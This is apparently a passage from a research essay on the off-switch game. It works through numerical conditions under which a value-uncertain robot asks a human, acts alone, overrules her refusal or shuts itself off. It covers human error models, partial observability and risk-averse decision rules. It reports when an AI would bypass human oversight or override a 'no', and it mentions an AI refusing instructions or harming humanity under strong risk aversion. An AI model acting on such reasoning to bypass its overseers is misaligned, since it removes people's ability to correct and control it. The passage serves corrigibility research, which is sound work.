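The left side uses the same outcome twice because the AI must act before it knows which function is right, while the right side uses two different outcomes because the humans will produce the one that fits. Shutdown therefore works like the free choice between A and B. If the AI's best compromise is poor enough, it will defer to the humans even when they are much worse than it would be at getting what they want.

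This fits the off-switch game if shutdown has a value of zero under each function. The compromise is then worth U₂(x) − U₂(h₂) if the second function is right and U₃(x) − U₃(h₃) if the third is. The inequality means the average of these two values is negative.

In Yudkowsky's counterexample, the second function rewards paperclips and the third rewards staples. An AI that fills half the universe with each will probably do better, on the average of the two functions, than anything humans would plausibly do. If value is proportional to the number of objects, the AI gets 50% of the maximum under each function. It would get the same average by making only paperclips, with 100% under one function and 0% under the other. To do better, humans would have to achieve more than half of what the AI could, and humans who liked paperclips would be unlikely to turn half the universe into them.

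More theories make the compromise worse. The table shows what share of the AI's best result the humans must achieve before the AI prefers shutdown, assuming that the theories are equally likely and that resources spent on one are worthless under the others. In the last column, value grows with the square root of the resources, so the first units add the most.

| Number of theories | Value proportional to resources | Value grows with the square root |
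|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% |
| 3 | 33% | 58% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |

Yudkowsky grants that a realistic AI would consider a very wide range of functions, which greatly favours the humans. But each function the AI rules out makes shutdown less attractive. When it saw the programmers coming and dropped the first function, the figure rose from 33% to 50%. The comparison also leaves out the option of avoiding shutdown to learn which function is right, and that option is Yudkowsky's main objection to relying on this kind of uncertainty.

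### Outcomes that suit every theory

The argument for shutdown assumes that no outcome is nearly the best under every theory, which is often false for a household robot. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about whether people with different moral views could agree on a good future, observes that people with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. These things are useful for almost any purpose. If Robbie can't tell whether Harriet cares about pleasure or about getting what she wants, reminding her to see a dentist is a good idea either way. He has little reason to ask first, and not asking does little harm.

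The conditions that favour shutdown may be more likely to hold for an AI that can remake the world than for one that books hotels. Forethought expects the agreement to break down once technology can shape lives towards one precise ideal. For example, a life designed for the most intense pleasure might end up as undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy, so someone who cares about satisfying preferences would find little of value in it.

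Even then, some pairs of theories allow an excellent compromise. In an example from Forethought, one group wants an ordinary human utopia and another wants as much total happiness as possible. The first could have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. If an AI were unsure which group was right, this division might give it 99% of the maximum under both theories, and it would prefer shutdown only if the humans would do better than that. The premise fails for any pair in which a small share of resources can satisfy one of the theories.

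Even when two theories always favor more resources, the same resources can serve both if they produce something both theories value. A society whose members are both blissful and wise could satisfy people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom. Forethought calls this a hybrid good, and thinks such goods are unlikely when each theory values something very specific. Similar theories may be harder to reconcile than different ones. Two people who value worshipping different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, since nobody can worship both gods in one act. Yudkowsky's premise is therefore most likely to hold for theories that always favor more resources and value incompatible things, like paperclips and staples.

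The theories can also differ too little to give the AI much reason to defer. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an imaginary AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, but isn't quite sure what that colour is. If colour accounts for 5% of the value, paperclips of any colour achieve at least 95% of the maximum under every theory the AI considers. Adding more colours to its list would add theories without lowering that minimum. The AI would prefer shutdown only if it expected humans to make almost as many paperclips as it could.

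## Human error and the shape of the belief

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off, because the car knows well enough what everyone wants from the trip and the child could hardly recognise a driving fault. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the passenger's limited reasoning. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) similarly argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who turns on manual driving by accident.

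Most people fall somewhere between the owner and the toddler. Write e(U) for the chance that the human gives the wrong answer about an action worth U, either by refusing a good action or by allowing a bad one. A wrong answer loses |U| compared with the right one. Deferring to a rational human is worth P, so deferring to one who errs is worth P minus the average of those losses, and

Δ = min(P, N) − E[|U| × e(U)].

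The second term is zero when the human is rational, so Δ can't be negative. If she isn't rational, Δ can have either sign, and a robot with a negative Δ bypasses her even when asking carries no penalty. The shape of the belief then determines both the value of correct answers, min(P, N), and how much probability lies on the values of U where she tends to go wrong.

### Errors that fade as the stakes rise

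The noisily rational human's errors follow a logistic curve. She misjudges an action with stake x = |U| with probability 1/(1 + exp(x/β)), so the expected loss is x/(1 + exp(x/β)). This loss is small when x is small, because little is at stake, and when x is large, because she is almost never wrong. It peaks at x = 1.28β, where she errs 22% of the time and the expected loss is 0.28β.

Under any belief, the average loss from human error is at most the peak loss of 0.28β, so the robot always defers when min(P, N) exceeds 0.28β. This holds even for beliefs with heavy tails, because the human rarely errs when the value is extreme. For Robbie's flat belief about the hotel, min(P, N) is 8, so he is certain to ask Harriet if β is below 28.7, though numerical integration puts his actual limit at about 43.

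The highest β at which the robot still asks depends on the shape of its belief, as this table shows. All the beliefs have a standard deviation of 28.9, and the Student's t distribution has three degrees of freedom.

| Belief | Mean of 10 | Mean of 87 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 43 | Never asks |
| Gaussian | 42 | 4.8 |
| Student's t | 31 | 13.5 |

Suppose β is 10 and the mean is 87. The robot with the Student's t belief asks Harriet, because its Δ is about 0.2, and the robot with the Gaussian belief acts without asking, because its Δ is about −0.1. Both beliefs have the same mean and variance, and both robots face the same human. The robots behave differently because the Student's t robot expects large losses from its mistakes, which Harriet would catch, while the Gaussian robot expects small ones, which she judges unreliably.

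When the mean is 10, the order reverses. If β is 35, the Gaussian robot asks and the Student's t robot doesn't. Student's t puts more of its probability close to the mean, on hotels worth about 10, and at that noise level Harriet's verdict on such a hotel is not much better than chance.

Even without the logistic curve, the human makes her mistakes where they matter least. Benavoli and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the human's comparison of two options. If the noise has a standard deviation of s, the expected loss peaks at 0.17s. They also consider a human who can't tell two options apart when their values differ by less than some limit, but chooses correctly otherwise. If she tossed a coin whenever she couldn't tell, her errors would lose at most half the limit on average.

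### The same error rate at every stake

People may not become more accurate when more depends on the answer. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested whether large rewards correct four well-known reasoning errors, such as neglecting base rates and being swayed by an irrelevant number. They studied 1,236 college students in Nairobi and raised the reward by a factor of 100, to more than a month's income. With the higher reward, the students took 40% longer to respond but performed only slightly better or no better at all. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases* reports a similar pattern in a task where participants could win or lose either 10 or 50 points.

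These experiments are evidence that trying harder does little to remove a bias. They are weaker evidence against the logistic curve, because the puzzles did not get easier as the reward grew. In the off-switch game, a higher stake can also make the right answer easier to see, since a dreadful hotel is easier to recognise than a slightly disappointing one. The logistic model suits proposals whose larger faults are easier to see, but a constant error rate may be more accurate when the faults are hidden.

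If the human errs with probability ε whatever the stakes, her errors lose ε(P + N) on average. The robot then defers only if

ε/(1 − ε) < min(P, N)/max(P, N).

Robbie's flat belief has P = 18 and N = 8, so he defers to Harriet if she errs less than 8/26, or 31%, of the time. Confident robots tolerate far less error. At a mean of 87, the robot with the Gaussian belief would bypass a human who erred more than about once in 8,000 answers, and the Student's t robot would bypass one who erred more than about once in 280. Heavy tails still make a robot more willing to defer, but neither of these robots would defer to someone who was right 99% of the time.

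With a rational human, a robot inclined to act gains N by asking, however large the possible payoff. If the human errs at a constant rate, a larger possible payoff reduces the benefit of asking. For example, if an investment is equally likely to gain or lose 10, P and N are both 5, and the robot asks if the human errs less than half the time. If one percentage point of probability moves from the gain of 10 to a gain of 5,000, N is still 5, but P rises to 54.9, and the robot asks only if the human errs less than 8.3% of the time. If she errs 10% of the time, Δ is −1.0.

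The robot bypasses her because she might refuse the windfall by mistake. The possible loss is no larger or more likely than before. A noisily rational human who also erred 10% of the time on gains and losses of 10 would almost never refuse a windfall of 5,000, and Δ would be 4.0. If P is infinite and N is finite, any constant error rate above zero makes the robot go ahead alone.

Clipping the rewards can have the same effect. Suppose the plan is worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01, and the human errs 10% of the time. Asking is worth 0.9 × 0.99 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.84 and acting is worth 0.49, so the robot asks. If the designer clips rewards at ±5, the robot values asking at 0.9 × 0.99 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.886 and acting at 0.94, so it acts. Under the original rewards, acting is worth 0.35 less on average than asking. Clipping lowers the highest error rate the robot will tolerate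 from 34% to 4.8%. With a rational human, the clipped robot skipped the question only when asking carried a penalty, but here it does so even without one.

### Overruling a refusal

A robot inclined to act gains by deferring exactly when the actions the human refuses are bad on average. Suppose the robot could hear the human's "no" and then decide for itself. Under the original rewards, a refusal would lower its estimate of the plan from 0.49 to −3.25, and it would stop. Under the clipped rewards, the estimate would fall only to 0.5. The robot would then conclude that she had probably made a mistake and act anyway, so it has no reason to commit in advance to obeying her.

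Milli and colleagues study a robot that, at each step, either follows a human's order or chooses a different action. They prove that the best possible robot follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If she isn't, a robot that infers her preferences from all her orders so far and acts on its best estimate does better for her than one that always obeys. In their simulations, with ten actions to choose from, the inferring robot's advantage over the obedient one was eventually larger when the human was more error-prone, but it took longer to appear because her orders were noisier evidence of what she wanted.

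By this standard, a robot committed to obeying loses a lot of value when the human errs, and a robot good at inference should drop that commitment. But the proof assumes that the robot's model of the human is correct, and Milli and colleagues doubt that any model of something as complex as human preferences will be. They recommend robots that err on the side of obedience.

If she errs 3% of the time but the robot with clipped rewards believes she errs 10% of the time, that mistake alone is enough to make it act without asking when asking would be better by its own rewards. Milli and colleagues found that some inference methods avoid this problem in their game. A robot using the preferences that make her orders most probable took the same actions whatever level of rationality it assumed, because a wrong β only rescales the estimated rewards and leaves their order unchanged. Their optimal robot,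 which averages over all the preferences she might have, did not have this protection, and neither does the robot in the off-switch game, where Δ depends directly on how much error it expects.

### Errors that grow with the stakes

Some decisions are harder when more depends on them. A large plan may be complicated or unlike anything the human has seen, and a crisis leaves little time to think. Benavoli and colleagues mention chess players who choose at random under time pressure, and Wängberg and colleagues cite stock trading in milliseconds, which no person can follow.

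Suppose the chance of error rises in proportion to the stake and reaches 50% at a stake of s. If stakes above s have zero probability under the robot's belief, the average loss from errors is E[U²]/(2s) = (μ² + σ²)/(2s). The mean and variance therefore determine the average loss from this human's errors, although the variance did not determine how much a robot gains from a rational human's answer.

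With s = 100, Harriet's errors lose Robbie 933/200 ≈ 4.7 on average, so Δ falls from 8 to 3.3. If every value in his belief is multiplied by 1.5, so that it runs from −60 to 90, the gain from correct answers rises from 8 to 12, but the loss from errors rises from 4.7 to 10.5, and Δ falls to 1.5. The wider belief gives Robbie less reason to ask, because scaling the belief multiplies the gain from correct answers by the scaling factor and the loss from errors by its square.

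The next table again uses the plan with a 1% chance of −50, and rewards are unclipped. In every row except the first, the human wrongly refuses the ordinary outcome of +1 in 10% of cases. Those rows differ only in her errors about the disaster.

| Errors about the +1 outcome | Errors about the −50 outcome | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.15 |
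| 10% | 90% | −0.05 |

The human in the last row is right about ordinary outcomes nine times out of ten, and disasters are so rare that her overall accuracy is about 89%. The human in the second row is right 90% of the time. Testing their accuracy on typical proposals would hardly distinguish them, but the robot should ask the human in the second row and bypass the one in the last row. The human in the last row refuses 10% of all proposals regardless of their value, so her refusals give the robot no information about whether a proposal is good or bad.

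### Five numbers and a correction

Wängberg and colleagues set out to cover every belief and every pattern of error with five numbers. They use the probability that U is positive, the average value of U when it is positive and when it is negative, and the probability that the human answers correctly in each of those two cases. In the notation used here, the first three numbers give P and N. Write e₊ for the chance that she refuses a good action and e₋ for the chance that she allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth

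(1 − e₊)P − e₋N.

The printed theorem appears to contain a slip. It multiplies N by the chance that Harriet answers correctly about a bad action, but the proof uses the chance that she answers wrongly. The proof is right, since a bad action goes ahead only if she makes a mistake. Checking the hotel example with a rational Harriet confirms this. The value of asking is 18 under the corrected formula, but 18 − 8 = 10 under the printed one, which is no better than booking.

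The corollary that compares acting with asking has a similar problem. Its printed condition for preferring to act requires the sum of two terms to be positive, although neither term can be, so no robot would ever prefer to act. Subtracting the corrected value of deferring from P − N gives the proper condition. The robot prefers acting to asking when

e₊P > (1 − e₋)N,

that is, when the gains she would refuse outweigh the losses she would stop. By the same method, it prefers asking to switching off when (1 − e₊)P > e₋N.

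Under the corrected condition, a robot inclined to act is quicker to bypass an overcautious human overseer than a lax one, and the effect strengthens with the robot's confidence. Suppose Harriet never approves a bad hotel but refuses 45% of the good ones. The gains she refuses are worth 0.45 × 18 = 8.1 and the losses she stops are worth 8, so Robbie books without asking. If she instead approved 85% of the bad hotels and refused only 5% of the good ones, she would refuse gains worth 0.9 and stop losses worth 1.2, so he would ask. If Robbie were more confident, with a belief running from −10 to 90, P would be 40.5 and N would be 0.5. He would then bypass Harriet if she refused more than 1.2% of the good hotels, even if she never approved a bad one.

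The five-number formula can be inaccurate, however, because it multiplies Harriet's error rate for good actions by the average gain. This is correct only if she is as likely to refuse a large gain as a small one. When a noisily rational human refuses a good action, the gain is usually small, so the formula overstates the loss. For Robbie's flat belief and β = 10, Harriet refuses 11.5% of the good hotels and approves 16.9% of the bad ones. The formula gives a loss of 3.4 from these errors, but the actual loss is 1.5. If she erred mostly on big decisions, the formula would understate the loss.

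Weighting each error by its stake fixes the formula. If e₊ is the share of the total expected gain that the human would refuse, and e₋ is the share of the total expected loss that she would allow, the formula is exact for every belief with a finite mean and every pattern of error. It needs only P, N, e₊ and e₋. But e₊ and e₋ depend on the agent's belief as well as on the human, so a designer can't measure them on one set of proposals and reuse them for another.

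Wängberg and colleagues keep every player rational, as game theory requires, by replacing the human who errs with a player they call anti-rational, who sometimes has the opposite utility function and tries to get the worst result. Benavoli and colleagues find this assumption counterintuitive, and in a later paper they call it unrealistic. They also object that the robot in this version never learns anything about what the human prefers.

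With two options, the description makes no difference to the numbers, because the only wrong choice is the worse one. It would matter if Harriet could choose among several hotels. She might then pick the second best by mistake, and a robot that modelled her mistakes as attempts to pick the worst would bypass her too often.

Some apparent errors may not be errors. The later paper by Benavoli and colleagues considers a human who has to choose between options she finds incomparable, such as a quiet room and a sea view. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The paper proves that such a human looks only partly rational to the robot. A robot that took her changes of mind for mistakes would have less reason to ask her, even about proposals she could judge well. The paper recommends letting her say that she can't compare the two.

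### Uncertainty the human can't resolve

A rational human can also give the wrong answer because she lacks information. Let V be the value she would expect the action to have, given everything she knows. She allows it when V is at least zero. If she knows everything the robot knows, the earlier formula still applies, with V in place of U:

Δ = min(E[max(V, 0)], E[max(−V, 0)]).

This can never be larger than min(P, N), because V is an average over what she doesn't know, so some gains and losses cancel before she answers. The robot therefore has a reason to ask only when she can resolve some of the uncertainty.

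Suppose Robbie has a Gaussian belief with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 28.9, and Harriet's knowledge accounts for only part of the variance:

| Share of the variance that Harriet can resolve | Δ |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.2 |
| 50% | 4.1 |
| 25% | 2.1 |
| 10% | 0.6 |
| 0% | 0 |

A more confident robot loses a larger share of its incentive to defer when Harriet can resolve only part of its uncertainty. If the mean is 87 and she can resolve half the variance, Δ is less than 1/200 of its value when she can resolve all of it. The standard deviation of V is smaller than that of U, so the same mean lies more standard deviations from zero, where the incentive under a Gaussian belief falls very fast.

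The shape of V can also differ from the shape of U. Under the belief with a 99% chance of 12.9 and a 1% chance of −277, Δ is 2.8 if the disaster is something Harriet would recognise, such as a hotel she knows to be a fraud. If it is a fire that nobody could foresee, V is 10 whatever happens and Δ is zero. A heavy tail of losses keeps a confident robot asking only if the human can recognise the proposals in that tail. Widening the robot's belief with doubts that no overseer could settle does not give it more reason to defer.

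### When each knows something the other doesn't

The formula for V assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In this game, the human and the robot each make a private observation, and then the robot acts, switches itself off or waits for the human's decision. Both want the same result, the human is perfectly rational, and waiting itself carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of strategies with the highest average payoff.

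In one example, a human wants to delete some files, and a robot has code for the job. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The code is legacy or modern with equal probability, and only the robot knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
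| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, allowing it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. The average payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

In the best pair of strategies, the robot runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, and the human answers as before. The average payoff is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The robot bypasses the human half the time even though she is rational, and this raises the average payoff they share.

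The legacy column shows why. When the robot sees legacy code, it believes that running it is worth +3 or −1 with equal probability. That gives P = 1.5 and N = 0.5, so an answer from a human who also knew the code would add 0.5. But if the robot asks this human, she refuses when the value is +3 and allows it when the value is −1, so she is wrong every time. On legacy code, a rational person who lacks one fact behaves exactly like Wängberg and colleagues' anti-rational player, which makes that player less far-fetched than it first appears.

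The problem disappears if the robot can tell her which code it has. She would then allow legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, for an average of 8/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot able to report its whole observation can always defer without loss. The same holds if the human already knows everything relevant that the robot has observed, even if neither knows the full state of the world. If instead the robot has all the relevant information that the human has, it never needs to defer.

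Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In another version of the example, the system may be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely:

| Human's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of her version number. The best robot asks her about both types of code. She refuses when she sees a 1 and allows the code when she sees a 2, for an average payoff of 1. If she can see the whole number, the best robot runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. She then refuses if she has version 1.0 and allows the code if she has either of the other two versions, which raises the average payoff to 4/3.

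If the robot kept asking about both types, the human's better information would raise the average only to 7/6, because she would allow code on version 1.1, which is right for type B and wrong for type A. If the robot asks only about type B, she can infer from the question which type she is judging. When she knows more, the best way to divide the decisions between them can change, and it may leave fewer of them to her.

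Garber and colleagues find similar reversals elsewhere. A robot may also defer less when it has less information, or when it can send a few more messages but still can't report everything it has seen. In some games, a single extra message takes the robot from always asking to hardly ever asking. Taking information away from the robot can lower the average payoff, but extra information or messages never do, as long as the robot and the human play as well as possible. So if the robot defers less because either of them has learned more or can say more, the human is no worse off by the payoffs in the game.

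That makes it unclear whether a designer should worry about the lost deference. Garber and colleagues reply that a payoff function may not capture everything the human cares about, so a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise that function could still do something she would object to. They leave open how often such games arise in practice.

The human in these examples knows the robot's strategy and draws the right conclusion from being asked. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores that the robot has asked, which they think is a more realistic model of limited human reasoning. Better information can then make her worse off, and the robot could help her more by keeping her less informed.

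The operator in Tong's warehouse has the same limitation. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30% and would stop the grasp only if it were above 34%, so the robot doesn't ask. Tong shows that repeated grasps can correct this. If the robot keeps grasping from the damaged shelf, 90% of attempts end in a fallen stack or a dropped item. Neither ever happens with a sound shelf, so a single accident convinces her of the hazard.

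The robot could also ask even though she will approve this time. If she knows that it asks only about hazards, she will change her mind before the next round because it asked. The robot loses 100 now to prevent a loss of 840 later, so it needs to be slightly more confident that she cares about the damage. If the next round counts for 90% as much as this one, the required probability rises from 12% to 13%.

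## Agents that weigh the worst outcomes more heavily

So far, the robot has judged each option by its average value. A designer might want it to give extra weight to disasters, as many people do. A little extra weight gives the robot more reason to ask Harriet, but if she sometimes makes mistakes, a lot makes it switch itself off without asking.

### Where caution comes from

A robot may reject a plan because it believes the plan could go very badly. It may also reject the plan because its utility function is curved, so that a loss of 50 is more than fifty times as bad as a loss of 1, or because its decision rule weights bad outcomes by more than their probabilities. Evidence that the plan is safe changes only the belief, so a robot with the curved utility function or the decision rule would be just as cautious about the next plan.

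Choices alone may not show whether an agent has a curved utility function or a cautious decision rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Standard theory gives both drinkers the same curved utility function. Buchak's *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) distinguishes them by treating attitudes to risk as a third component of rational choice, alongside utilities and probabilities. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2020), Pettigrew replies that the standard theory can accommodate every preference Buchak's can. The distinction matters for a robot because Good's theorem on free information covers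 any utility function, however curved, but not every decision rule.

Maximin is the most cautious rule considered here. It picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst q per cent of outcomes, and a robot that uses it picks the option with the highest such average. Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, sorts the outcomes from worst to best, u₁ to uₙ, and computes

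u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Here p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and so on. The risk function r rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a 50% chance counts for only a quarter of its size. Conditional value at risk is the special case where r is 0 until p reaches 1 − q and then rises linearly to 1. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) lets the weights range over an infinite interval, which allows the rule to incorporate maximin preferences.

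### One plan under several rules

This example uses the plan from the discussion of clipping, worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01, and a human who errs 10% of the time. If the robot asks, it gets +1 with probability 0.891, 0 with probability 0.108 and −50 with probability 0.001. Each entry in the table is the certain payoff that the robot would consider as good as the gamble. The curved utility is 1 − exp(−αU), which curves more sharply as α increases.

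| How the robot evaluates its options | Act | Ask | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Curved utility, α = 0.05 | −1.2 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Curved utility, α = 0.1 | −8.7 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Average of the worst 5% | −9.2 | −1 | 0 |
| Maximin | −50 | −50 | 0 |

For acting, the worst 5% consists of one percentage point at −50 and four at +1, which averages (−50 + 4)/5 = −9.2. For asking, it consists of 0.1 percentage points at −50 and 4.9 at 0, which averages −5/5 = −1. This average leaves out all of asking's +1 outcomes, so the small chance that Harriet approves a disaster makes asking score worse than switching off.

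Under the two milder forms of caution, asking beats the best alternative by about 0.7, compared with 0.35 under expected value, because they make acting look bad but preserve most of the value of asking. With stronger caution, the robot switches itself off. For risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ, this happens once k reaches about 8. Harriet then never hears about the plan, although it would have been worth 0.84 to her on average if the robot had asked.

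The ranking also depends on how many plans the robot considers together. If it had 100 independent plans like this one, the worst 5% of results from asking about all of them would average about +31, so the worst-5% robot would ask. With 50 plans, it would still switch itself off. A robot with the curved utility in the table avoids this inconsistency, because if it rejects one such gamble, it also rejects any number of independent copies.

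### How reliable the human has to be

If Harriet never errs, the worst 5% of results from asking consists of 1 percentage point at 0 and 4 at +1, which averages 0.8, so the worst-5% robot asks. It still asks as long as she errs less than 2.7% of the time, whereas a robot using expected value asks at error rates up to 34%.

Even when the human makes no errors, a tail-averse robot often gains nothing by asking. Robbie's flat belief about the hotel implies a 40% chance that Harriet refuses, so the worst 5% of outcomes from asking are all zero. Asking therefore scores the same as switching off, and even a slight penalty for asking makes him switch himself off. He gains by asking only if he thinks the chance of a refusal is above zero but below 5%, whereas a robot using expected value gains most when it is unsure whether Harriet will approve.

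A robot using maximin never has a positive reason to ask about a plan that might be harmful. If the human makes no errors, asking and switching off both have a worst outcome of 0. If there is any chance that she would approve a disastrous plan, asking has the same worst outcome as acting.

### Must an agent value free information?

The case for deference through uncertainty can be set out as an argument with three premises:

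1. Deferring is a free way to learn what the human prefers.
2. An agent should never prefer to choose without free information.
3. The human's answer shows what she really prefers.

Neth accepts the first premise for the sake of argument, but notes that a proposal might change the human's preferences and that a robot could have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. He mainly objects to the other two premises.

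The second premise rests on Good's theorem, which assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* (Ye) describes an agent with r(p) = p² that refuses free evidence. The agent must choose between a gamble that pays 2, 1 or 0 and one that pays −1, 4 or 0, with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 respectively. A free test would show whether the result will be 0. Without the test, the agent values the first gamble at 0.28 and the second at 0.14, so it takes the first. If the test rules out 0, those values become 1.11 and 1.22, so it switches to the second. If the test confirms 0, both gambles pay the same. Taking the test therefore amounts to taking the second gamble, which the agent currently considers worse.

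The same thing can happen to Robbie if he hears Harriet's answer and then decides for himself. Suppose he uses the worst-5% rule and she errs 5% of the time. After a "yes", the chance of disaster falls to about 1 in 1,900 and the worst 5% of results from acting average +0.46, so he goes ahead. After a "no", he switches off. But before he asks, the worst 5% of results from the whole exchange average −0.5, so he would rather switch off at once than ask, even though he would follow her answer if he heard it.

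Neth adds that agents with imprecise probabilities, which use a range of probabilities where the evidence doesn't support a single figure, can also have reason to avoid information. Agents that follow Bayes' rule only approximately can too, because if an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, there is some situation in which it must refuse free information to maximise expected utility.

The third premise fails if Robbie mishears Harriet, or if she lies, deceives herself or answers strategically. Neth models all of these as a fixed chance of a wrong answer. If Robbie is 90% sure that Harriet wants the hotel, he books it without asking once that chance exceeds about 1.2%. Neth argues against solving this by making the robot assume that people never mislead it, because a robot with such a poor model of people would do badly at many tasks, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, and so would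 probably not be deployed in critical roles.

### Replies to the critique

How strong these objections are depends on whether Harriet's decision takes effect automatically, as Neth acknowledges in a footnote. If it does, and she never errs, the dominance argument answers both objections to the second premise, because every rule in the table ranks deferring at least as high as acting or switching off, and the robot doesn't need to update its beliefs. The argument doesn't help with the third premise. If Harriet can approve a disaster, deferring is sometimes worse than switching off, so the decision rule matters again.

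Ye defends the value of evidence in another way, arguing that an agent certain to follow the plan it judged best beforehand should always welcome free evidence, even if it doesn't know how it will update. Evidence gives the agent more plans to choose from, and it can still carry out any plan it had before. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should stick to an earlier plan that it no longer prefers. If Robbie does, then in the example where Harriet errs 5% of the time, he switches himself off regardless of her answer, because that was his best plan beforehand. He has no reason to avoid her answer, but he also ignores it, so Ye's principle can hold when Robbie doesn't defer.

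Another reply is that designers shouldn't build agents with these decision rules. Neth grants that this is reasonable, but points out that many people are sensitive to risk and might want their AI agents to share that attitude. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* treats the choice of an agent's attitude to risk as a neglected part of alignment. There is also disagreement about whether refusing information is a defect. Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that it can be rational not to look at evidence when the gains from good evidence don't make up for the risk of misleading evidence. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues that, if Buchak's kind of risk avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can even be commendable from the standpoint of knowledge.

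Failures to defer might also be rare. Neth replies that a single one could be catastrophic if the change were irreversible, and that misleading signals are common. He asks defenders to show that AI agents are very likely to maximise expected utility, be certain that they will update correctly and have perfect access to human preferences. The first two conditions aren't needed if the human's decision is binding and she never errs. His point about human error is harder to answer. If the human errs, designers have to give the robot a reasonable initial belief, which may be as difficult as specifying the right reward function, the task the game was supposed to spare them.

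Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, which means that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. A robot built this way would shut down when Harriet told it to, without first calculating whether obeying was worthwhile. But this rule doesn't give the robot a reason to ask her in the first place.

### Errors in the estimated tail

A robot can easily misjudge the probability of a rare disaster. With an error-free human and a penalty of 0.1 for asking, overweighting the worst outcomes provides a partial margin of safety. A robot using expected value asks about the +1 or −50 plan when it puts the chance of disaster between 0.2% and 90%. The worst-5% robot asks when it puts the chance between 0.01% and 4.5%, because averaging over only the worst twentieth of outcomes gives the disaster twenty times the weight. If the true chance is 1% and both robots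 estimate 0.1%, only the worst-5% robot asks. If both overestimate it at 5%, the worst-5% robot switches itself off and the other one asks.

With a human who errs 10% of the time and no penalty for asking, the margin of safety no longer comes from deference:

| Rule | Acts if the estimated chance of disaster is | Asks if it is | Switches off if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Below 0.22% | 0.22% to 15% | Above 15% |
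| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Below 0.21% | 0.21% to 7% | Above 7% |
| Average of the worst 5% | Below 0.10% | Never | Above 0.10% |

The worst-5% robot is less likely to carry out a plan whose danger it has underestimated, but it protects Harriet by shutting down rather than asking her. The milder rule hardly moves the point at which the robot starts asking, because it also gives extra weight to the chance that she wrongly refuses a good plan. Risk aversion therefore narrows the range of estimates over which either robot defers. None of these rules helps if the robot gives the disaster no probability.

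### Training AI agents to avoid risk

Recent proposals for risk-averse AI mostly concern an agent's attitude to its own resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends a utility function that flattens out as the agent's wealth grows. An agent with the essay's example function would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe's resources. People could therefore pay it a small wage not to rebel, even if its goals were bad. Forethought prefers this kind of function to rank-dependent rules such as Buchak's because an agent that maximises expected utility has less reason to revise its own preferences.

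The robot in the off-switch game cares only about human welfare, and Forethought warns against combining that goal with strong risk aversion. Such an AI might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raised the chance of a terrible future. In an extreme case, it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out something worse. Forethought thinks risk aversion better suits an AI that aims to follow instructions within constraints. For that AI, the worst outcome would be seriously disobeying, so risk aversion would give it a reason to defer.

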